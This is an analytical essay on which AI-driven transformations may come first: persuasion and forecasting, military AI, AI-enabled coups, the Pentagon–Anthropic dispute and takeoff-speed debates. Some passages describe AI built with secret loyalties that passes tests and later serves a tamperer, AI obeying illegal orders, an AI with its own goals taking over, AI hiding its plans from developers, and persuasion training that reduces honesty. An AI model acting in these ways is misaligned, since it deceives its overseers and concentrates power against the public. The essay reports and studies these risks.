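AI forecasters have been especially poor at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved in November. That miss alone would be weak evidence, since 5% events do happen, but Alexander notes that forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Governments that asked AI forecasters how long they had to prepare for more powerful AI would probably get an estimate that was too long.

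### Persuasion and reliance

An AI that can talk someone out of a false belief can probably also talk someone into one. The best-known evidence comes from two sets of experiments on older models.

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published a study of about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it with evidence that addressed that person's reasons for believing it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later. This surprised many people who had thought that facts could not change conspiracy believers' minds.

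Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues later tested how well 19 models could persuade people on political questions, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that worked best also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. A company that selects for persuasiveness could therefore make its models less honest without intending to.

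A real propaganda campaign probably changes fewer minds per message than these experiments did, because the participants had agreed to pay attention, while a propagandist has to get people's attention first. But the owner of a chatbot that people consult every day already has their attention, and could change the chatbot's instructions overnight.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes two dangers besides persuasion. People who hand their thinking to AI may get worse at it, and therefore worse at noticing when the AI is wrong. People and AI systems also increasingly learn from each other's output, which narrows the range of ideas both draw on. If a million students ask one model for essay topics, their essays will resemble each other, and later models may train on those essays. Yang and colleagues think AI could also improve people's reasoning as nothing has before,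 but that this will not happen by default.

All these effects depend on how much people rely on AI for information. In a 2025 survey of six countries by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, 24% of people said they had used AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% a year earlier. Only 6% had used it to get news. The current figures are almost certainly higher. But people can use AI without relying on it. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may still do what the doctor says.

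### Unequal access and secret insight

Forethought worries that the rich could get richer if forecasts keep improving with more computing power. A bank or a government could then outmanoeuvre its rivals by buying better forecasts.

So far, spending more on AI forecasting seems to give only a small advantage. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a 2025 contest in which the makers of the 15 best bots spent about $1.40 a question, compared with $0.50 for the bottom half. Yet hobbyists regularly finished in the top five, and people who spent more time on development did not score better overall. Private information might help more than computing power. An intelligence agency could use the same AI system as a newspaper or an opposition party, but give it intercepted messages that they will never see.

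In a comment on Lizka Vaintrob's Effective Altruism Forum post about the first type of transformative AI, a reader worried that a government with authoritarian leanings might get the best strategic AI first, use it to make its hold on power permanent, and never tell the public that the AI existed. The government would not need to spread any lies to do this. Vaintrob agreed that the outcome depends on who gets access as well as on what people build. The reader's worry seems more realistic after a year in which a few companies and officials knew for months about weaknesses in the world's encryption.

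Oliver Sourbut replied that a tool can sometimes protect against its own misuse. Checking whether a proposal has some property, such as concentrating power, often takes less work than writing a proposal with the properties one wants. For example, if a government spent months using AI to draft a 600-page law with a well-hidden way to postpone elections, an opposition party with a weaker AI could check in an afternoon whether any combination of clauses lets anyone postpone an election. If checking is easier, defenders could keep up with far fewer resources, as long as they had decent tools of their own.

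This only works if defenders can see most of what is happening. It does little about a secret government system, because nobody outside has a proposal to check. Defenders also have to know what to look for, as Sourbut pointed out. Suppose the law doesn't affect election dates but lets a minister choose the officials who decide which parties may stand. If the opposition asks its AI whether anyone can postpone an election, the AI could truthfully answer no, and the party might look no further.

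### Tools that help people collude

Better coordination also helps people whose cooperation harms others. Forethought mentions price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots, and warns that AI companies might collude against the rest of society.

Sourbut answers that the victims of collusion have a large incentive to block it, if they can see it coming and can organise. Suppose four companies could gain $25 million each by fixing prices, at a cost of $15 to each of ten million customers. The customers would lose $150 million in total and the companies would gain only $100 million, so the customers should be willing to spend more to stop the price-fixing than the companies would to protect it. In practice, four companies can easily coordinate, but ten million customers won't organise when each stands to lose only $15.

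Easier coordination could help customers more than companies, because companies could already coordinate. But companies have money and a clear reason to buy coordination tools early, and a confidential system could hide their deal from the customers paying for it. A system for finding allies can help criminals find each other if it keeps everything secret, but governments and corporations can use it to watch people if outsiders can look inside. Forethought has no good solution to this conflict between privacy and openness.

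Forethought still favours developing some of these tools, since companies racing to build powerful AI may need them to agree on a slower pace. It also thinks somebody will build them anyway, perhaps with less care. This second argument is reasonable for facilitation in the open, where the potential for misuse is low, but much weaker for confidential negotiation, where even an early, careful developer would struggle to find out what customers were using the product for.

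### Easy to build, hard to trust

Two years ago, according to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, the main obstacle to tools like these was the quality of AI models. Today's models could already support many useful tools, but often nobody has put in the work to build them. That obstacle should shrink too as AI takes over more of software development. Anyone with enough computing power could then have a strong fact-checking or forecasting system built quickly. The remaining problems would be getting people to trust the right systems and making sure those systems are right on questions where nobody can easily check the answers.

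Trust can reinforce itself, because wide use makes people trust a source, and that trust brings more use. If a mediocre fact-checker becomes popular first and rates its competitors as unreliable, its users may never learn that a better one exists. Forethought calls this *trust lock-in*. Automation could make it more likely, because building a good fact-checker now takes editorial judgment and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of, whereas a propagandist could build one just by buying computing power if that were all it took.

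An AI's answers are easier to check in some subjects than in others. A developer can improve a forecasting system by comparing its predictions with what happened. There is no comparable test for a philosophical argument, and people are poor judges of whether an explanation has clarified something or only feels as if it has. An AI trained to give answers that people find helpful could become extremely good at sounding right. People might then rely on it for questions such as whether AI systems are conscious, and have no way of noticing a mistake.

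Forethought may be too pessimistic about adoption by ordinary people. Chatbots reached about a billion weekly users while their answers still included made-up facts, so people will clearly adopt a convenient AI source before anyone has shown that it is reliable. Institutions are slower. Alexander remarks that it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously, and Forethought points out that someone inside an organisation has to stake their reputation on a new tool. Officials rarely suffer for ignoring a good forecast, but they may have to explain to a parliamentary committee why they followed a bad one from a machine.

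### How far the change has gone

Asking an AI is now an ordinary way to find something out, and almost anyone can get a forecast in minutes that once took a team of experts weeks and cost thousands of dollars. There is no good evidence yet that governments make better decisions as a result, and no arms treaty relies on a confidential AI auditor. The change so far looks closer to Forethought's social media stage than to literacy or liberal democracy.

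The harmful version could arrive sooner than the one Forethought hopes for, because hundreds of millions of people could come to depend on a few chatbots without any new law, treaty or government purchase. If the owner of one of them then decided to favour a party or a country, that might affect who holds power before AI had replaced many workers, and the influence could be very hard to detect. This is only a possibility, since nobody has shown that a chatbot has decided an election.

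Better collective decisions require institutions to change their procedures and rivals to trust the same machines. Even on optimistic assumptions, the verification systems are a few years away. By autumn 2026, AI research at one company was already moving about twice as fast, so it could advance a lot in those years. The path Forethought describes is therefore plausible for changes in what people believe, but rather unlikely for changes in how countries cooperate unless governments start funding the difficult parts now.

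An agreement between rivals that only AI could have verified would be better evidence of a transformation than any count of users. So would a large group of voters changing their minds because of what their AI assistants told them. The agreement would probably be public, but the shift among voters might be visible only to the company that ran the assistants.

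## AI in armed forces and in the hands of those in power

AI could also shift power without changing anybody's mind. An army that finds targets faster than its enemy, or flies better drones, may win a war it would otherwise have lost. Rulers who can replace soldiers and officials with AI need fewer people to cooperate, so they have less reason to care what people want. Both changes could begin before AGI.

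### How long a military lead lasts

A new weapon changes the balance between states only while rivals lack it. Every army needs machine guns, but nearly every country can make or buy them, so they give nobody a lasting advantage. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses this example to separate important technologies from strategic ones. The paper measures how strategic a technology is by multiplying three factors: its importance, how far its costs and benefits fall on people other than the firm or military service that pays for it, and how far those effects favour one country over its rivals. The second factor matters because it gives the state a reason to step in. A technology that scores zero on any of the three isn't strategic.

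A military lead lasts longest in technologies that depend on accumulated experience. Much of the knowledge behind stealth fighters is spread across large organisations, so a rival can't get it by stealing blueprints or even by kidnapping engineers. Ding and Dafoe therefore expect that how long a lead in military AI lasts will vary by application. Software that recognises objects in reconnaissance images, or predicts which supplies a unit will need, builds directly on open civilian research, so an army that gets it first will struggle to stay ahead. A lead may last much longer in advanced weapons where AI must work as part of a complex system.

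The best AI models are less open now than in 2021, but models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about half a year in security work. If the gap is similar for analysing satellite images, most armies take longer than that to buy new technology.

Chips are harder to copy. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's second-tier H200 is the most advanced AI chip China can buy under licence, and that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. This matters more for an army that wants to run thousands of copies of a planning system, which takes a data centre full of good chips, than for one that wants a drone to recognise a tank, which takes one small chip.

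Having a technology first is also of little use to a badly organised army. In the 1930s Germany had an early lead in radar, but its navy told the air force nothing about the work. Two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected approaching British bombers, but no fighters took off to meet them. Britain had connected its own radar to an air defence system that was ready for battle. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to take decades to spread effectively if it follows the pattern of earlier technologies with equally broad uses. Armies at war tend to change faster, because those that don't may lose.

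### What AI has done in recent wars

In the war in Ukraine, soldiers steer small attack drones by radio, and enemy jamming often cuts the link just before the drone arrives. AI can lock on to the target and finish the flight alone. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of those ranges, an army needs about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7, so it can hit five times as many targets with the same number of drones.

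That would be an enormous effect, but it is an estimate, not the result of a controlled test. Jamming can also be overcome without AI. Both sides fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. Russia was the first to use these drones widely and Ukraine soon copied them, as one would expect with cheap weapons made from civilian parts.

Ukraine's raid of 1 June 2025 shows how easily people can credit AI for results that may have had other causes. Ukrainian agents smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked bombers at several airfields. Satellite images confirmed that the drones had destroyed bombers. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated about 20. Ukraine's security service also said that AI took over when drones lost their signal. Outsiders can't tell how many drones that applied to, or whether the raid would have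 failed without it, so the raid is weak evidence about AI, though it is strong evidence about cheap drones and surprise.

In the US–Israeli war on Iran, the American military used AI more extensively than in any previous war, according to the South China Morning Post. One system was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers data from many sources, analyses it and recommends possible operations. Extensive use does not show that AI made much difference. To measure Maven's effect, one would have to know which targets officers would have found without it, how much later, and how many of its recommendations were wrong. The United States also already had far stronger air forces than Iran.

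A better measure of what Maven does for a military staff comes from exercises. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that a US Army corps using Maven had roughly matched the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, but the saving would still be large if a war required 200 people. It matters for politics inside a country as well as for fighting abroad, because it is easier to choose 20 people for their loyalty than 2,000.

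### How AI could make a coup easier

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its men refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the general fact that even dictators depend on other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate.

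The analysis then considers AI that is better than the best human experts at skills that matter for seizing power, such as developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. A plotter with such AI could manage with fewer accomplices. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could go wrong.

- A state replaces officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to whoever is in charge, instead of to the law. An official who receives an illegal order might resign or call a journalist, but an obedient AI would carry it out.
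- Someone gives an AI a secret loyalty while building it. The AI behaves well in tests, the army installs it, and it later serves the person who tampered with it. If AI helps to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on.
- A few people in an AI company or a government get abilities that nobody else has. They use them to gain power step by step, until they are strong enough to stage a coup.

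Replacing many commanders with copies of one AI is dangerous because the copies will probably all make the same decision. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs the help of 50 commanders, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If 50 copies of one AI hold those posts and all decide the same way, the chance falls to about 5%. The same uniformity can protect a country if the developers have trained the AI to refuse illegal orders and the training works, because all 50 copies would then refuse. The risk therefore depends heavily on who trains the AI and who can check the training.

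Davidson distinguishes three kinds of takeover in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*. In a military coup, plotters subvert existing armed forces. A private group could build its own AI-controlled force. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle the courts and other checks on executive power, which might not look like a coup. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that established democracies are also vulnerable.

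They want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several outside groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

### Objections to the coup analysis

The most important objection to this AI coming first is that it would arrive late. A system that beats the best human experts at strategy and weapons design is close to AGI, or past it. If so, AI-enabled coups would follow from some other transformation, such as the automation of AI research, and couldn't come first. This seems right about the extreme version, in which a handful of people need almost nobody's help. But rulers don't have to replace everyone. AI wouldn't need superhuman ability to read every message sent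 in the officer corps and help them find the few commanders who would refuse an order.

The need for physical force is another obstacle. Drones can kill people, but they are bad at arresting them, guarding a building or running a power station, and robots still struggle outside controlled settings. A private army of machines would also need factories that neighbours and spies could see. A self-built force is therefore fairly unlikely in the near future. The obstacle is smaller for someone who takes control of weapons that a state has already automated.

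It is also unclear how a small group would keep such abilities to itself, since the leading companies' models were very close in capability in 2026. But an intelligence explosion could widen the gap, and a few people inside one company might control its best model for months before anyone else could use it. Anthropic faced an awkward choice when it restricted Mythos, because keeping a powerful hacking tool away from criminals also meant leaving it with a few organisations. Sharing it more widely would have made that power less concentrated but easier for criminals to get.

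A commenter on the LessWrong edition of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI with goals of its own would then have a very good chance of taking over. This risk might deter a sensible plotter, but many plotters in history have misjudged their allies, so it is more an added danger than a safeguard.

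### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon have already had a dispute over who decides what military AI may do. They signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 but later disagreed over its terms. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance in the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

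"Lawful" uses of AI can include some autonomous weapons and surveillance, because no American statute bans such weapons outright and government agencies can buy some personal data that they would need a warrant to collect themselves. AI could turn millions of such records into a detailed picture of what each citizen does. Anthropic was therefore asking for limits beyond the law, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to set them.

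When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and stops defence contractors from freely using it in their Pentagon work. The effect on contractors probably matters more to Anthropic than the contract, which was worth about as much as the company earned in a day by autumn 2026.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the judge considered it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Morse (2026) explains in *The D.C.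 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that this designation was based on a government purchasing security law, which lets the defence secretary act at once on urgent national security grounds. Stanciuc reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) that the majority found "ample support" for the label. The judges in the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

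The rulings concern different laws, so they don't formally contradict each other. Together they mean that the government can't use one law to punish a company for its views but can still exclude it under another. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that it never got the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

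Each side feared one of the dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe. The Pentagon didn't want to depend on a model that an outside company could change, perhaps in the middle of a war. This is close to the worry about secret loyalties, though Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Those conditions would have limited what an AI could do for whoever commands the army. Both worries are reasonable, but addressing one makes the other worse, because a supplier that can block an illegal use can probably block a legal one too.

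The case also suggests that one company's refusal is a weak check on a government with other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, almost immediately after the talks with Anthropic failed. Davidson and colleagues recommend that states buy from several companies to protect against a secretly disloyal model, but this also lets officials choose whichever supplier sets the fewest limits. Limits that apply to every supplier would need to come from Congress or the courts.

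### What the United States and China said

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement cited in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Agreement on conventional weapons has been harder to reach. At a summit in Spain, the United States and China both declined to join a declaration on the responsible use of military AI, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported.

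Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made some progress in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. These measures could help stop an accident from turning into a war, but they don't restrict any weapon.

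The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in any military decisions AI makes. Later in the interview he described a narrower rule, under which no "major military operation" should begin without a human. That rule might cover only the decision to start a campaign, whereas the first would also cover a single drone choosing a truck as its target.

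Neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks, as Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. The article presents this as Xi's own remark, not an agreement, and doesn't mention military decisions. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

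Even a signed agreement would need to define autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reports that China counts a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off once it is running. Under that definition, a drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would not qualify.

The term "involved" is just as flexible. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in 2024 that Israeli officers in Gaza sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked as a militant before approving a strike. The Israeli army disputed this account. At that pace, one officer could approve about 180 strikes an hour, and each would still count as having a human involved.

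So the November understanding is best treated as a sign that both governments are willing to talk. The 2024 nuclear statement is firmer because it is in writing and concerns one rare decision that only a few people can make.

### Gradual change, sudden discovery

Most military change from AI will probably be gradual. Armies have to buy equipment, train people and persuade rival services to share data, and opponents copy whatever works. Software is the main exception. If Bondar's estimate is right, a country that already owns a million drones could make them about five times as effective with a software update, provided they carry suitable cameras and chips. Satellites can photograph drone factories but can't show which software the drones run, so other countries might learn of the change only when a war began. The country that made the update couldn't be sure it would work, since an untested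 weapon may fail against a real enemy, and that uncertainty might make the country more cautious.

Inside a state, the shift could be slow for years and then suddenly matter a great deal. Suppose a government replaces a tenth of its remaining officials with AI each year to save money. No single year looks alarming, but after 20 years only about 12% of the officials are left. The consequences may not appear until a leader gives an order that the replaced officials might have refused. The public could learn from budgets and payrolls how many officials had gone, but not whom the AI would obey.

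Outsiders may get little warning from the companies that supply the AI. The public learned what the Pentagon wanted from Claude because Anthropic refused and went to court. If the company had agreed, the terms might have stayed confidential.

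## How the candidates compare on timing

Even if AI changes armies and governments slowly, it may change them before it changes most workplaces, because workplaces may take even longer. Comparing the six candidates therefore means estimating, for each, when AI will be good enough and how long it will then take to affect who holds power, what people can do or which plans still work.

### Five factors

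Forethought suggests five things to consider when judging the order:

- Technical requirements: what AI still has to learn to do, and whether there is an easier way to get the same effect.
- Attention and investment: whether anyone is already building the technology, or will have a reason to, and who might resist it.
- Time to transformation: how long it takes to refine, deploy and adopt the technology.
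- Comparison: whether the existence of one technology makes it likely that another already exists.
- Deliberate effort: whether funders, engineers or the public could push one technology ahead of another because of its expected effects.

The table shows how these factors apply as of December 2026. The entries are judgments based on the evidence about each candidate, and several could be wrong.

| Candidate | What AI still lacks | Investment | Time from ability to effect | What else it depends on | Deliberate effort |
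|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Judgment about what to study; reliability without supervision | Very high | Months | Chips | Some company heads want a slower pace |
| Ordinary work | Reliability on whole jobs; dexterity | Very high | Years in offices, longer elsewhere | Robots; reorganised firms | Licensing and job protection could delay it |
| Mathematics and science | Little in mathematics; practical skill in laboratories | High | Days for a theorem, years for a drug | Laboratories, trials, factories | Mostly encouragement |
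| Computer security | Little | High | Days to months | Little | Restricted access; faster patching |
| Belief and decisions | Little for persuasion; proven trustworthiness for treaties | High for chatbots, low for civic tools | Months for habits, years for institutions | Existing apps and platforms | A few groups promote helpful versions |
| Armed forces and states | Little for surveillance; a lot for replacing soldiers | High | Weeks for software, years for reorganisation | Drones, chips | Governments mostly push it forward |

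The candidates differ most in time to effect. Security gets a short time because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to slowly adopt AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *AI as Normal Technology*. The two Princeton computer scientists are best known for arguing that AI will change the economy slowly, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the speed here.

AI research gets a short time for a similar reason, since the company that builds the AI is also its first customer.

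The speed of AI adoption varies much more in ordinary work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in studies often needs another three to five years for approval, integration into clinics and training for doctors. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and money to adopt AI quickly.

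The way the candidates depend on one another also favours AI research coming first, because automating it could speed up all the others. Automated researchers could design better office software, robots and drones, whereas automated office work would help AI research mainly by funding it. So the other candidates may follow soon after AI research is automated, but automating office work first could do little to advance AI research.

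### Ability and effect can come in different orders

Suppose, using invented dates, that AI can do most office work at the start of 2027 but takes three years to spread. Suppose also that AI companies automate their own research at the start of 2028, and that this takes effect in six months. Automated research would then change the world in mid-2028, and automated office work would do so in 2030, even though AI could do office work a year earlier than research.

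If automating research takes three years longer than expected, it happens in 2031 and takes effect in the middle of that year, eighteen months after the automation of office work does. In this example, any delay of more than eighteen months reverses the order in which the two take effect.

Real forecasts move by much more than that. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, and their median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years closer.

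With six candidates, even a clear favourite may be unlikely to come first. Suppose AI research is expected eighteen months before each of the other five, and the errors in the expected dates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of two years. AI research would then come before any particular one of the others about 70% of the time, but before all five only about 37% of the time. Anyone who plans for the most likely order should therefore expect that a different order is also fairly likely.

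### Whether much changes before AGI

The order in which the candidates arrive matters more if important things happen before AGI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that many would. He reasoned that a worse version of something is usually easier to build, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as a good one. He expected AI that could make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year to arrive before AI that could make it grow by 100%, probably years before.

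Under a test Christiano proposed, quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, a takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the start of the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so it would be obvious. The name is a little misleading, because in a slow takeoff AI has large effects *earlier*, while it is still weaker than AGI.

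In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was writing about the dangers of superintelligence long before the current AI boom, went through Christiano's argument line by line. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone. He thought Christiano had assumed, without good reason, that an AI with 95% of the technology would have at least a tenth of the effect.

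Yudkowsky gave several reasons to doubt this. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago, it was close to doing so but produced no useful power. Regulation can also keep a weaker AI from having much effect. If AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients gain little, because approval and manufacturing take nearly all the time. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its developers would have good reason to behave well, but one that could hide all its plans might carry them out.

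Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether the difference between chimpanzees and humans is a good guide to AI progress. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but almost none of our effect on the world, which suggests that a small improvement in intelligence can make an enormous difference. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI companies try to make every model useful. Yudkowsky still thought the example showed that a small change in design could produce a huge range of abilities at once.

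As of late 2026, companies have built useful AI well short of superintelligence, more than a billion people use it, and heads of government discuss it at summits. This fits Christiano's picture better than Yudkowsky's. But economic growth has stayed close to its usual rate, as Yudkowsky expected. None of this is much evidence for or against the concealment argument, because that argument concerns systems more capable than today's.

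### Problems with Christiano's test

Steady progress in AI can fail Christiano's test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part starts small, it can grow for years without much effect on total output.

For example, suppose AI produces 1% of the world's output and its output quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output grows by 6% in the first year, 14% in the second, 42% in the third and 113% in the fourth. In the four years before that final year, output rises by only about 79%, so it never doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This therefore qualifies as a fast takeoff under the test, even though AI's output grows at the same rate throughout. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew even faster in 2025, though this pace is unlikely to last.

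Even in this example, people would get two or three years of very unusual growth as a warning. That is little time to rebuild a tax system, but it is very different from the sudden end Yudkowsky describes.

AI Impacts applied the test to history by looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, and one of them seems to coincide with the start of farming. By this test, the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff and the agricultural revolution was probably a fast one. People most often compare transformative AI to these two revolutions, so the historical comparison is inconclusive. The figures for ancient output are also very rough.

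### What past technologies suggest

A better way to check Christiano's argument is to ask how often technologies have jumped ahead of their earlier trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports on 38 trends, such as the speed of Atlantic crossings and the height of buildings. Ten events each clearly produced more progress on some measure than another century on the old trend would have. At least one such jump appeared in 32% of the trends. The researchers picked many of the trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so that figure is too high for technology in general.

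On average, these large jumps accounted for about 14% of a trend's total progress. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies. Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but they happen often enough that a plan shouldn't assume there will be none.

The individual cases are more useful than the averages. Aircraft got faster gradually after 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two pilots did this in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, so years of gradual progress appeared in the record as a single jump.

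AI agents could have a similar effect on office work. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes only about 37% of 100-step jobs, but at 99.9% per step it completes about 90%. An employer might see little use for the first agent but replace a department with the second, even though the error rate fell steadily between them.

A jump on one measure may also matter less than it seems. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, when the fastest ships took over a week, but a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as TNT by weight, but Grace found no clear evidence that they were at first a cheaper source of explosive power. Measures of particular product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for other kinds of measure.

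This evidence supports a compromise between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views. AI's general ability will probably improve fairly smoothly, as computer chess did, while some of its effects arrive suddenly when it becomes reliable or cheap enough. Candidates with such a threshold are the most likely to surprise people. Breaking a cipher is an extreme case, because an attack does no harm until it is fast enough to be practical.

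### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think most disputes about AI progress focus too much on ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and describe four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn to work with them, and then organisations and laws adapt. The last stage is often the slowest because many people have to agree. For example, air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks. They expect the economic and social effects of AI to take shape "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*).

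The two also argue that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that people can have access to a technology without using it much or using it well. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but they were largely curious early adopters, and a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. In one survey, 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% the year before. In a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan cited an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

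These numbers are old, and AI has become far more useful since then. The general point has held up better, because most firms still use AI lightly and it has had little visible effect on national productivity figures.

Forethought gives four reasons why people might nevertheless adopt AI quickly:

- Some technologies need few users. Most people never look at satellite data, but they all benefit from weather forecasts based on it. A few journalists or advisers could spread AI forecasts in the same way.
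- Companies can add AI to products that people already have, as email providers did with spam filters.
- AI assistants could recommend other AI tools and do the work of switching to them.
- Adoption can speed up suddenly when a product becomes reliable or cheap enough, or when everyone else has it. Smartphones and automated translation both went from rare to very common in less than ten years.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples supports Forethought. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which decided automatically when to think for longer. Use of thinking models rose dramatically, without users having to learn anything, because they no longer had to choose the models themselves.

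People can also be badly wrong about how far a technology will spread. Forethought quotes an optimistic 1991 paper about publishing linked documents on computers, which argued that such a system could be valuable with a tiny readership and that matching the readership of serious books would be hard. The World Wide Web exceeded that readership within years.

Even so, Forethought's fast examples took several years. That would be quick for office work but slow compared with AI research, where METR thinks one company has already doubled its pace. The more slowly AI spreads through the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to, the later it will transform ordinary work, medicine and public institutions. Slow diffusion would delay AI research and hacking much less, because neither depends on millions of people changing their habits. It could therefore lead to something closer to Forethought's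 silent path, with a sudden burst of AI progress in a society that had hardly adapted.

Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept this, because they don't think automated AI research will lead to superintelligence. They think better technical design cannot remove limits outside the system, such as the need to learn from use in the real world. They acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. METR's findings don't show that recursive self-improvement will continue without people, but they make Narayanan and Kapoor's view of automated research the weakest part of the case for slow change.

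### When one model drives several changes

The six candidates are less separate than they appear in the table, because the same general models can serve all of them. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect a series of transformative changes across many fields rather than one large step when AGI arrives.

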